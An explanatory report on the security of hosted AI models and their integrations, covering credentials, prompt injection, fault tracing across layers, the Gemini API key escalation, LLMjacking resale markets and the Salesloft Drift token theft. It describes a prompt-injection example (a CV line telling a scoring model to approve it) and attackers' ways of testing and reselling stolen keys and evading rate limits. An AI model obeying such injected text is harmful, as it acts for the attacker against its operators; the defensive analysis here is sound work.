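# Security of AI APIs and third-party integrations: authentication, authorisation and tracing faults to the model or the application

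## How hosted models and integrations add ways into a system

A large language model is a very big file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that computes text from them. Most users rely on a hosted model, which a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google keeps on its own servers. They send it text over a network and get text back. Programs do the same through an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to send requests to another. With a short piece of code, a shop can add the model to its website and then link it to its mailbox, order records or calendar.

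Every such link gives an attacker a possible target. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something into the system or take something out, and adding a hosted model enlarges it. A hosted model also makes faults harder to trace, because several organisations run parts of what looks to the customer like a single chat window.

### One request, from the chat box to the weights and back

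Suppose a shop's support page has an AI assistant, and a customer types a question about a late parcel. The question first reaches the application, which is the shop's own web server and holds the customer's login and order history. The application passes the question to the harness, the software around the model that builds its prompts, keeps its history and runs its tools. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) defines the harness as everything in an AI agent except the base model. The shop's developers may have written the harness, or the shop may have bought it from a supplier.

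A model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness sends the whole background each time. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, studied four desktop assistants and divided each request into a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a list of available tools with descriptions, and the context, which includes what the user has asked so far.

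The request then goes to the provider's API with a credential. Anthropic, for instance, requires a key in the header of every request and ties each key to a "workspace", a subdivision of the customer's account. The inference service behind the API consists of the chips and software that load the model's weights and compute a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The weights are used only to turn a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next one.

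Where the shop bought its access determines who runs the inference service and who holds any retained text, and the chat window doesn't show the customer which arrangement applies. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Anthropic as the data processor for customers of its own API, but Amazon Web Services (AWS) as the processor on Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting out models. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the model maker's software into accounts that the maker cannot enter, so the maker has no access to logs, prompts or replies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 requires 30-day retention by default. Anthropic holds the retained text on its own API, while on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS holds it and may have people review it.

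The model's first reply is often a structured request rather than an answer for the customer. It names a tool, such as a parcel lookup, and fills in the order number. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the harness does, using credentials that the shop gave it. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore strictly separates the model's proposal from the executed action. A harness that checks proposals can refuse bad ones. The assistants that Li and Gao tested did little such checking, and could still try to run a tool that appeared in the conversation history but no longer existed.

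The harness reaches the courier through a connector, which is software that lets an AI application read from or act on another service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The AI application acts as the "host" and opens one "client" for each "server", a program that gives access to the outside service. Any application that supports MCP can use any server that does. A server may run on the user's own machine or at a web address on someone else's.

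According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, servers should receive only the context they need, while the full conversation stays with the host. The host has to enforce this design principle, and a server still receives whatever the model wrote into the tool's parameters. The harness adds the courier's answer to the prompt and calls the model again, and this time the model replies with a sentence for the customer.

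| Layer | Who runs it | What its operator can read |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The shop | The customer's account, the question and the final answer |
| Harness | The shop or a supplier | The full prompt, every tool call and every result |
| Provider API | The model's maker or a cloud company | Each request and reply, and the key that came with it |
| Inference service | Usually the same company as the API | The same text, plus server settings and the exact model version |
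| Weights | The maker trains them; the inference operator holds a copy | Nothing: a file keeps no record of requests |
| Connector | The shop, the outside service or a third party | The parameters of its own tool calls and the data it returns |

The customer interacts only with the top row. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) makes the same observation and argues that security reviewers should examine the whole web application, because the risks are in several layers hidden behind the visible page.

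### Credentials, and programs that misuse them

Authentication means establishing who is making a request, and authorisation means deciding what that requester may do. A hotel receptionist does both by checking a guest's passport, then issuing a card that opens the guest's own room and the gym but no other guest's room.

An API key combines authentication and authorisation rather crudely. It is a string sent with each request that identifies an account or project, and it often grants access to whoever holds it. Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys* states that a key identifies the calling project but not the person using it, and that a stolen key has no expiry date, so a thief can use it until the owner revokes or regenerates it. The shop's ten thousand customers therefore all reach the model provider under one identity, and only the shop's own application can tell them apart.

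An OAuth token is narrower. It lets one service act on a user's account at another service without the user's password; anyone who has clicked "allow" so that a scheduling app can read their calendar has created one. A token should work only at the service it was meant for, and the receiving server has to check this. The Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* warns of servers that skip the check and accept tokens meant for somewhere else. (Remote MCP servers also rely on a longer authorisation sequence, which has weak points of its own.)

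Keys and tokens are old technology, and their failures are well understood. Prompt injection is a newer problem, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C gives an example from recruitment. A firm asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve the application. The candidate doesn't need an account on the system to do this.

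David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, since it predicts each token from a single sequence of text, whoever wrote it. Training and markers around untrusted text make an attack harder, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

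On this view, the better comparison is the confused deputy, a program with legitimate permissions that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to write debugging output to the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote the output there and the billing records were lost.

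An assistant with connectors is in the same position as the compiler, except that ordinary prose can misdirect it. David C therefore recommends limits outside the model, and quotes a rule of thumb that the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out on X, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email would have no more privileges than the stranger has.

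### Counting the ways in

The attack surface grows quickly, as these invented but realistic numbers illustrate. Before the shop added its assistant, its support site had two entry points, the login page and the admin interface.

The hosted model adds three more ways in: the API key, the shop's account on the provider's web console, and any files the shop has stored with the provider. Administrators use Anthropic's console to manage keys, usage data, settings and user permissions, so a stolen console login may be more useful to an attacker than a stolen key. Anthropic's *Files API* warns that any key with access to a workspace can open every file in it, whichever customer the file came from. If the shop's application accepts a file's identifier from a user, one customer could read what another uploaded.

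Suppose the shop then adds connectors to the courier, the support mailbox and its document store. Each adds a token, a server endpoint (the address at which the server accepts requests) and a stream of incoming content. The three connectors therefore add nine ways in, bringing the total to 14 (2 + 3 + 9).

Incoming content is the way in that a conventional review would most easily miss, because an attacker can use it without breaking anything. Anyone can email a support address, for example. *AgentRedBench* (2026) describes every integration an agent reads from as a channel that an outsider can write into. Tool descriptions are also incoming content, because the harness copies them into the prompt before any customer asks anything. Li and Gao collected 67,057 MCP servers from six public registries, and their scan of part of that collection found 833 with exploitable flaws in their code and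 18 with suspicious or vulnerable descriptions.

The total of fourteen is still a poor measure of danger. It weights a token that can only track parcels the same as one that can send mail in the shop's name. It also treats the points as separate, although a thief with the API key may get the stored files as well. Most importantly, it leaves out combinations of integrations. *AgentRedBench* studies attacks that enter through a read from one integration and do their damage through a write to another. Three connectors allow six such ordered pairs. With ten connectors, the total rises to 35 and the number of pairs to 90.

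A permission check on each step will not necessarily catch harm that arises from a series of authorised actions, which *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes. For example, a shop's assistant may have permission to read a customer's address and to send email. Sending that address to a stranger uses both permissions as the shop granted them. A list of what the model can reach is probably more useful than a list of ways into the system. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written on behalf of NCC Group, a firm that sells security consulting, gives similar advice. It recommends treating the model itself as a potential attacker and giving it access to nothing that an attacker should not have.

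### Finding the layer at fault

If the assistant starts giving customers wrong delivery dates, the fault may lie in the model, the application or the inference service. A model-level fault comes from the trained weights, so it is present in every product that uses the model. An application-level fault lies in the software, settings or permissions around the model. A fault in the inference service does not fit neatly into either category, because it can affect every application that depends on the provider even when the weights are sound.

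In principle, the shop can trace the fault by changing one layer at a time, keeping the others fixed, and checking whether the fault remains. If the wrong dates persist with a different model, the old model alone did not cause them. The courier's connector played a part if replacing it makes the wrong dates disappear. A model's output is partly random, so each comparison needs many runs.

Researchers who control the whole stack can get clear results by changing one part at a time. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) reports an experiment on 241 science tasks in which the researchers kept the model the same and removed individual parts of the harness in turn. Each part was meant to prevent a particular error. The number of tasks showing that error rose from 4 to 28 without the library of skill notes, from 0 to 30 without the checks that ran before each action, and from 14 to 48 without the memory.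 The researchers ran each reduced version only once, but increases this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Comparisons that control fewer variables are harder to interpret. *ProbeAgent* (2026) ran one model, Claude Sonnet 5, in four harnesses and found 105 failures in one and 30 to 40 in each of the others. The choice of harness may not fully explain this gap, because the search generated new test environments as it went, so the four did not face identical tasks. The harness with the most failures also ran out of time on 46% of its attempts, compared with 12–13% for the others.

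The shop is in a much worse position than either team because it can change its own prompt, harness and connectors but cannot keep the provider's side from changing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists what may change behind an unchanged API: further training, a new system prompt, quantisation (storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save money), different chips or compilers, or requests routed to a misconfigured server. An outsider can see at most that the answers have changed. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that API users lack the weights and, in most cases, even the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Even the French government's model-comparison platform, described in *compar:IA* (2026), cannot verify whether a proprietary API's answer comes from the language model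 alone or from extra processing, routing or tools around it.

Open-weight models are somewhat easier to check, because their makers publish the model file and an outsider can run a reference copy to compare with the hosted version. Even so, the model's name is little guide to the service a host provides. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured hosts of such models in late 2025 and found that prices were fairly similar, while speed, context length (how much text a request may contain) and error behaviour varied much more. The team works for a service that measures and routes API traffic, so it has a commercial interest in those differences.

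Providers can hold the weights and server settings fixed, but they see only the text that reaches them. They do not know what is in the shop's database or why its harness built the prompt as it did. On Bedrock, the model's maker does not see the text either. Fully testing a live product one layer at a time therefore usually requires two or three companies to cooperate.

Even then, the method would fail on some faults, because they occur only when two layers fail together. Zhang and colleagues crossed four harnesses with four models and measured how often each pair finished a run normally and returned a usable result, right or wrong. They then compared each pair's rate with the rate predicted from the averages for its model and its harness. To take invented figures, suppose model A finishes 90% of runs in both of two harnesses, while model B finishes 90% in the first and 50% in the second.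 Model B and the second harness each average 70%, and the overall average is 80%, so the predicted rate for model B in the second harness is 70 + 70 − 80 = 60%. The actual rate is 50%, and the ten-point gap is due to the combination. In the real data, such gaps changed sign from one benchmark to the next, so it is risky to call any harness or model simply the weak one.

Security faults often involve both the model and the application. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) studies attacks in which hostile text influences the model's output and an ordinary component, such as a database engine or a page template, then acts on that output without checking it. The attack would fail if the model ignored the text or if the component checked its input, so a test that replaces one layer at a time would trace the fault to both.

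Hardy met the same difficulty at Tymshare. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct until somebody gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. Changing one layer at a time shows which conditions are necessary for a failure, but who should have prevented it depends on what each party had promised and could foresee.

### How flaws get on the record

Software companies already have processes for handling flaws. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each recorded software flaw an identifier, so that a company and its suppliers can be sure they are discussing the same one. A disclosure policy sets out where to report a flaw, what testing the company permits and when the finder may publish. It may include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and within the rules. A bug bounty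 pays for reports that qualify. These processes were developed for programs that a vendor can patch, and security specialists still dispute whether a weakness in a model's weights should get a CVE.

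## Public Google API keys that gained access to Gemini

In November 2025, researchers at Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked credentials, reported a flaw to Google. They had found thousands of keys that could call Gemini, Google's family of AI models, in the source code of public web pages. Google had instructed developers to put such keys in their pages, and at first the keys gave no access to anything private.

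### How a map key became a Gemini key

Google Cloud customers organise their work into projects. Each project has its own bill, permissions and list of enabled Google services, and every API key belongs to one project. According to Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Google used a single type of key for two very different purposes. The key identified which project a request came from, so that Google could bill the right customer, and it also controlled access to private data.

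A key used only for billing can be public, and often has to be. When a web page shows a Google map, the visitor's browser sends the key, so any visitor can read it. Google's Maps documentation therefore told developers to paste the key into the page. The security checklist for Firebase, Google's toolkit for building apps, stated that API keys are not secrets.

Suppose the shop with the support assistant followed this advice three years ago, when it added a map of its branches to its website. Last month, one of its developers switched on the Gemini API in the same project to try it in an internal prototype. From then on, the key in the map page also worked for Gemini, although the developer had not touched it and Google had sent no email and shown no confirmation box.

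The keys gained access to Gemini because they were unrestricted by default. An unrestricted key worked with every service enabled in its project, including services that the owner enabled years later. Google's console showed a warning about unauthorised use beside unrestricted keys, but a developer who read it in early 2023 could not have connected it with Gemini, because the Gemini API did not exist yet.

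Exploiting the flaw took almost no skill. An attacker could open the shop's page, copy the key from its source and send Google an ordinary request. Only the page visit reached the shop's own servers, so the shop's logs would have shown nothing odd.

The key gave access to any files that the project's developers had uploaded through the Gemini API, and to their cached content, which is long material that developers store with Google to avoid resending it with each request. If the shop's developer had tested the prototype on real customer complaints, a stranger could have read them. The stranger could also have run prompts at the shop's expense, which Leon estimated might cost thousands of dollars a day on a single account. Or they could have used up the project's quota, so that the shop's own Gemini features stopped working.

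### Customer error or privilege escalation

Google first said the system was behaving as intended and classified the report as a "Customer Issue". This position has some merit, because Google let customers restrict each key to particular services, and a customer who had limited the map key to Maps would have been safe.

Leon called the flaw a privilege escalation, which means that someone gains more access than they were supposed to have. Leon's reason was that the developer published a harmless key, and Google's system later gave it new powers without anyone telling the developer. A misconfiguration is normally a setting that was wrong when someone chose it, but this developer had followed Google's guidance at every step. Leon also criticised the use of one format for both public and secret keys. A safer design has a publishable key for web pages and a separate secret key for servers, so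 that nobody can mistake one for the other.

Leon's argument seems stronger, mainly because Google was better placed to prevent the problem. The person who switched on Gemini may never have looked at the map page, and the person who built that page may have left the company. Google had a record of both the existing keys and the enabled services, so it could have warned the customer or excluded old keys from the new service. The argument depends on Google's earlier advice, because if Google had always told developers to keep these keys secret, publishing one would have been the developer's mistake.

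Google changed its mind after the researchers sent examples from its own websites. One key had been in the source of a Google product's public page since at least February 2023, according to copies in the Internet Archive. The page had no AI features, but the researchers were able to use the key to get a list of available models from the Gemini API. Google's own engineers had missed the problem, so it was hard to argue that any careful customer would have avoided it.

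### What the scan measured

The researchers searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, an archive of about 700 tebibytes of public web pages and their code, and found 2,863 live keys that could call Gemini. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies, recruitment firms and Google.

This is good evidence that the flaw affected well-run organisations, but the total number of exposed keys could be much higher. Common Crawl covers only part of the public web and no mobile apps, whose code anyone can unpack with free tools. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* describes a scan of 250,000 apps by Quokka, a mobile security company. Quokka found Google keys in 39.5% of the apps, with more than 35,000 different keys in total. That count includes Google keys of any kind, and only some would have given access to Gemini.

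The web scan also cannot show how each key was exposed. Some developers may have created a key for Gemini and left it in a web page, which would be an ordinary leak and not Google's fault. The researchers could rule this out for Google's own key because the Internet Archive had dated copies of the page. The count also does not show that anyone misused the keys or that the projects behind them contained private files. A key that can list models has access to the API, even if nothing is stored there.

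Evidence of harm came later, in three accounts relayed by Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026). A developer in the company's Slack community said that an attacker had run up a bill of $1 million, a Canadian small-business owner reported a bill of $10,000, and a developer on Reddit described $82,000 of charges within 48 hours. These are the victims' own accounts, and Truffle Security has a commercial interest in the subject. The Reddit developer described a stolen Gemini key, which may never have been a map key. The accounts are therefore better evidence of how much a stolen key can cost than of how often this flaw was the cause.

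### Seven months from report to fix

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | Truffle Security reports the flaw |
| 25 November | Google judges the behaviour to be intended |
| 2 December | Google reclassifies the report as a bug, raises its severity and asks for the full list of keys |
| 12 December | Google shares its repair plan, having begun to block exposed keys from Gemini |
| 13 January 2026 | Google rates the flaw "Single-Service Privilege Escalation, READ" |
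| 19 February | The 90-day disclosure period ends while Google is still working on the root cause |
| 7 May | The Gemini API starts blocking unrestricted keys that have long been dormant |
| 19 June | The Gemini API stops accepting any unrestricted key |
| September | Google's planned date for rejecting all standard keys |

"READ" in Google's rating presumably refers to reading data. All three victims whose accounts Truffle Security published complained about money, which suggests that the rating covered only part of the damage.

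The June change fixed the original vulnerability. Google announced that the Gemini API would no longer accept unrestricted keys and told customers to restrict their old keys or create new ones. An old, unrestricted Maps key therefore no longer gives access to Gemini, whichever APIs its owner enables.

Google also designed a replacement for the old "standard" keys, which identify only a project. Each of the new "authorization" or "auth" keys described in its Gemini API documentation belongs to a service account, an identity that Google Cloud gives to software rather than a person. The owner can set permissions for that identity. Auth keys work only with the Gemini API by default, and Google says that it quickly disables any that it detects in public. A thief can still copy an auth key and use it until somebody disables it.

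It is unclear whether Google met the September deadline. In early September its documentation still described the cut-off as upcoming. Google staff confirmed in a developer forum discussion, *Account restricted to AQ. keys requesting AIza key restoration*, that AI Studio, the company's website for Gemini developers, now issues only auth keys. Some users wanted the old format back because of trouble with other software, and Google asked them to report incompatible tools. In late November, *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*, a guide from Abbi Labs, which sells website scans, still warned that a key in the old format might be a Gemini key. This is weak evidence that some old keys still work, since the guide may be out of date. The deadline matters little for the map keys, because the June change had already shut out the unrestricted ones.

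### The market for stolen model access

Thieves were stealing access to AI models well before the Gemini case. The cloud security vendor Sysdig dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024 and calls the practice "LLMjacking", after cryptojacking, the secret mining of cryptocurrency on someone else's computers. Model access is easier to turn into money than most stolen data because the thief can sell it by the month and the buyer needs no technical skill.

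The most detailed account of the trade is Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November by its threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident response business. Mandiant sells help with attacks like these, so Google has an interest in the subject too. Its investigators had dealt with cases in finance, retail, technology and transport across the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut off access.

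The attackers usually began with stolen or exposed cloud credentials. *LLMjacking*, by the security engineer Marc David (2026), summarises several of the methods in Google's report. One group collected companies' AI keys from public code on GitHub and tested each key by asking a model for a single token of output. Such a request costs almost nothing, and the victim's detection tools missed it. Another group, which Google tracks as UNC6993, got in through a badly configured service account key. It also ran a fake portal for joining a community of AI users, where it tricked people into pasting in a live access token. Because these tokens are issued after login, a thief who has one can skip both the password and the second login step.

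In several cases the victim had never used the AI service, and the attackers enabled it themselves using credentials with sufficient permissions. This resembles the Gemini flaw, where enabling a service also made an existing account much more valuable to a thief. A company with no AI products may therefore still need to watch for AI charges.

Some groups specialise in breaking in and others in selling what the first group took. Google calls the sellers' services "LLM Mixers". A mixer pools many stolen keys behind one address, forwards each subscriber's request with one of the keys, and keeps count of what each subscriber uses. The model provider sees a request from the victim's account and bills the victim. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, attributes demand for cut-price access to the high cost of the leading models and to rules that bar them from some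 regions. (Buyers also have little assurance that the model they get is the one they paid for.)

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, a report by the security vendor Pillar Security, describes a service that resold hijacked access at 40–60% below the retail price. Jet Night, a service described in Google's report, offered unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. Google believes that Jet Night runs on stolen keys.

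According to Google's report, one attacker made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, or about 17 a second, and Jet Night's trade cost one victim almost $1 million. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours"), presents these figures as parts of a single episode. That would put the price of each call at about $2, which would imply very long prompts or very expensive models. But Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, gives the two figures separately. A bill of $1 million in eight hours would also be hard to reconcile with Google's own summary, which mentions $100,000 for a single day and $1 million only as a running total. The $1 million may well cover more calls over a longer period, in which case $2 a call is too high.

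The victim probably lost far more than the thieves gained, whatever the cost per call. Jet Night would have to sell nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 to take in $1 million. A reseller that pays nothing for the model can afford to offer unlimited use and has no reason to discourage waste.

Billing practices help hide the theft. Unit 42 points out that many providers don't cap an account's token use, because customers don't want their work interrupted, and add up the charges at the end of a billing cycle. A victim who checks only invoices may learn of the theft weeks later. The theft may also harm people other than the account holder. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, argues that stolen access gives criminals a cheap supply of AI agents for attacks.

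GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. The company sells secret detection, so it benefits from reporting a large number. Some of the growth must reflect the growing number of developers who use AI services, and the count doesn't measure how many secrets were stolen. GitGuardian also found secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol. These files tell an AI application which servers to connect to, and developers often include the credentials for those servers. Anyone who shares such a file with the rest of a project's code also shares the credentials.

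### What each remedy stops

| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped keys, each limited to one service | A map key that also opens Gemini | Theft of a key made for Gemini |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of old keys found in web pages, code or backups | Use before the credential expires |
| Spending caps | Charges above the cap | Access to stored files |
| Leak detection | Further use of a key once a scanner finds it | Use before then, and theft that leaves no public trace |

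Scoped keys would have prevented the Gemini flaw, and they take little effort to set up. Google now requires anyone who creates a key in its Cloud console to select at least one service for it. But a scope protects a customer only if the attacker cannot change it. UNC6993 tried to create new keys and enable more services in its victims' projects, and ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Permission to create keys or enable services therefore needs tighter control than the keys themselves. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical security incident.

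Ordinary API keys have no expiry date, a gap that short-lived credentials fill. If the key in the shop's map page had expired after an hour, a copy in a web archive would be useless. Short-lived credentials help less when a thief gets a token that is still valid, as happened when people pasted tokens into UNC6993's fake portal. They also help less when a thief steals the longer-lasting credential behind a token, because the thief can use it to issue more tokens.

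Spending caps are the only remedy in the table that limits the loss when all the others fail. The Reddit developer lost $82,000 in 48 hours, or about $1,700 an hour. A cap of $500 a day would have limited the loss to around $1,000. A billing alert, which Google's documentation recommends, is weaker because it only sends a message, and charges continue until somebody acts on it. However, a cap also stops the customer's own requests once it is reached. A thief or a malicious competitor could use up the shop's allowance each morning and leave its assistant unavailable for the rest of the day.

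Whether a company limits each account or the whole project also matters. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's description of an attacker who continually created and deleted service accounts to get round rate limits. The attacker also tracked the growing charges on the victim's billing page. A limit on each account does little to stop this, because every new account starts with a fresh allowance. A cap on the whole project or organisation would still work if the attacker couldn't raise it.

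Defenders need to find leaked keys before thieves' scanners do. Pillar Security found that the resale service it studied began testing targets on average two to eight hours after public scans had revealed them, so a weekly check would be far too slow. Detection also depends on knowing which strings are secret. Google had told developers for more than a decade that its keys were not, so a scanner that followed its guidance would not have flagged a map key. Scanning public pages also won't find a token that someone typed into a fake portal or that a thief took from an outside supplier.

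Any key inside an app that calls a model directly from a customer's phone or browser is effectively public, so these apps need further protection. Google advises developers to send such calls through their own server, which keeps the key and can check who is making the request. Firebase also offers App Check, which requires evidence that a request comes from the genuine app and not from a script with a copied key. According to Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026), Firebase planned to enforce this from 2 November for all apps that use its tool for calling Gemini, though developers could postpone the change until 21 January 2027. The delay was for developers whose customers still had older versions of an app without the check, because enforcement would stop those versions working.

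None of these remedies involves changing a model, because Gemini's behaviour played no part in the flaw. Google's servers accept or reject a key before any prompt reaches the model, and a request for a list of stored files doesn't use the model at all. Better training would not have stopped the resellers either, because a prompt sent with a stolen key can be identical to one from the paying customer. The flaw was an application-level fault, but Google set the permissions and defaults that caused it, and the customers who were billed could not have fixed them.

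## Customer data taken with tokens stolen from an AI chat supplier

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, acquired it in 2024. According to The Record, companies typically connected Drift to their other systems to keep track of their dealings with customers. One of those systems was Salesforce, an online service that stores records of customers, sales and support requests.

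In August 2025, a thief used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat supplier, to copy records out of many companies' Salesforce accounts. Drift held the tokens, so its customers could not have found them by checking their own web pages, as the owners of the exposed Google keys could have.

### From a GitHub account to customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate and published the first findings in early September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that an intruder had access to the company's account at GitHub, a site for storing source code, from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically. In the same months they explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers'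 integrations.

CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub or AWS, or why the tokens were in that environment. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), by the security firm SpecterOps, reports that Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, which probably explains the access to AWS. Scripts use these credentials to install new code on a company's servers, so control of the GitHub account could lead to control of the servers. The workflows fit this explanation because workflows often have access to such secrets.

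The most detailed account of the thefts is *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks the thief as UNC6395. It dates the Salesforce thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August, so they began about five months after the first known access to GitHub.

Salesloft initially indicated, wrongly, that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief also had tokens for Drift Email, another integration, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

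### A search for more credentials

In Larsen and colleagues' example, the thief first ran four short queries to count the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a company's Salesforce records. Another query listed the 20 active users who had logged in most recently, with their names, job titles, email addresses and phone numbers. A further query fetched up to 10,000 support cases.

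Google's investigators think the thief mainly wanted credentials. After copying the data, the thief searched it for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a likely place to find credentials, because people asking for help paste in settings, error logs and sometimes passwords.

So the harm could spread to people who had never dealt with Drift. For example, the shop with the support assistant might once have sent a password to its accounting software company in a support request. If that company used Drift and kept its support cases in Salesforce, the thief may now have the password. Larsen and colleagues therefore advised affected companies to search their Salesforce records for secrets and revoke any they found.

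These companies had to assume that any such secret was compromised. The thief deleted the query jobs in Salesforce, but the logs survived, so a company could still work out which records had been taken. However, the thief searched the data for passwords after taking it, so the company's logs would not show what the thief found.

### Why the tokens were enough

Drift's tokens, like those that people pasted into UNC6993's fake portal, were issued after login, so the thief needed neither a password nor a second factor. An administrator at each company had logged in once to approve the connection, and from then on Salesforce checked only the token. The process for issuing tokens can also have flaws, but the thief didn't need to exploit any. The arrangement is deliberate, because a chat agent has to record enquiries at night, when no employee is available to type in a code.

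Services commonly issue two tokens together. The access token goes with each request and usually expires soon, while the refresh token lasts longer and lets the application obtain new access tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reported that UNC6395 also took refresh tokens. The attackers could therefore have continued after the first access tokens expired.

In each customer's logs, the thief's queries appeared as the activity of Drift, an application the customer had approved. The thief did not need to cause a failed login or a password reset, which many security teams watch for. A customer who knew how Drift normally behaved might still have noticed clues in the logs. Most of the network addresses that Google published belonged to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and Drift's own servers would have had little reason to use it. One of the programs that made the requests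 used the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests a tool for collecting data from one organisation after another.

Probably few customers were watching that closely. SpecterOps suggests that most saw Drift as just another approved app in Salesforce and did not consider that the tokens were in Salesloft's cloud. The safety of their Salesforce records depended on Salesloft's security as well as their own and Salesforce's.

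This dependence grows with every supplier. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has given tokens to ten suppliers and that each has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A supplier is also a more attractive target than a single customer, because a thief may not find five months of work worthwhile to get into one company's Salesforce account, but the same work on a supplier can open hundreds of accounts.

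### How many organisations, and how access ended

Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, only 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later report by The Hacker News (2025). At least one victim was a cyber security company, according to Cyber Daily.

The number of organisations that lost data probably lies between the two figures. Google's 700 includes organisations that were only potentially affected, and the 22 leaves out any company that kept quiet or had not finished investigating. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* suggests that the number is nearer the higher figure. Neither figure measures how much each victim lost, which varied a great deal. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found that the thief had not touched its Salesforce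 records but that Drift Email had exposed one email account. Elastic had received no notice that it was affected, and found out only because it started its own investigation when the news broke.

Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August, according to the security vendor Field Effect. The next day, twelve days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift's Salesforce connection. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store and later disabled all its integrations with Salesloft's products. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens after confirming their theft on 28 August, so they may have worked for a week longer than the Salesforce tokens. The link between Salesforce and Salesloft was back by 7 September, SecurityWeek reports.

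Having a central supplier helped only with revocation, because two companies could cut the thief off from every customer's Salesforce account at once. But passwords and keys that the thief had already found in support cases kept working until their owners changed them.

### Whether the AI mattered

The breach was an application-level fault, specifically a failure to protect stored credentials. The thief took tokens from a cloud environment and used them to send ordinary database queries to Salesforce. News coverage often described Drift as an AI agent, which could suggest that someone had tricked a chatbot, but nothing in Google's or Salesloft's findings involves a prompt. The same tokens would have fetched the same records if Salesloft had replaced Drift's model with a better one or with scripted replies.

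The AI product was still the reason the access existed. An assistant is more useful if it can look up a customer's history, so companies have an incentive to connect it to as many systems as they can. That access can be broad. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, a user who links Google services to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can have it search and send email, change calendar events, and share or delete files.

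The Drift case shows that a review of an AI supplier should cover its storage of credentials as carefully as its model. It cannot show that companies gave an AI agent more permissions than they would have given an ordinary chat tool, because conventional sales software also asks for broad access to customer records.

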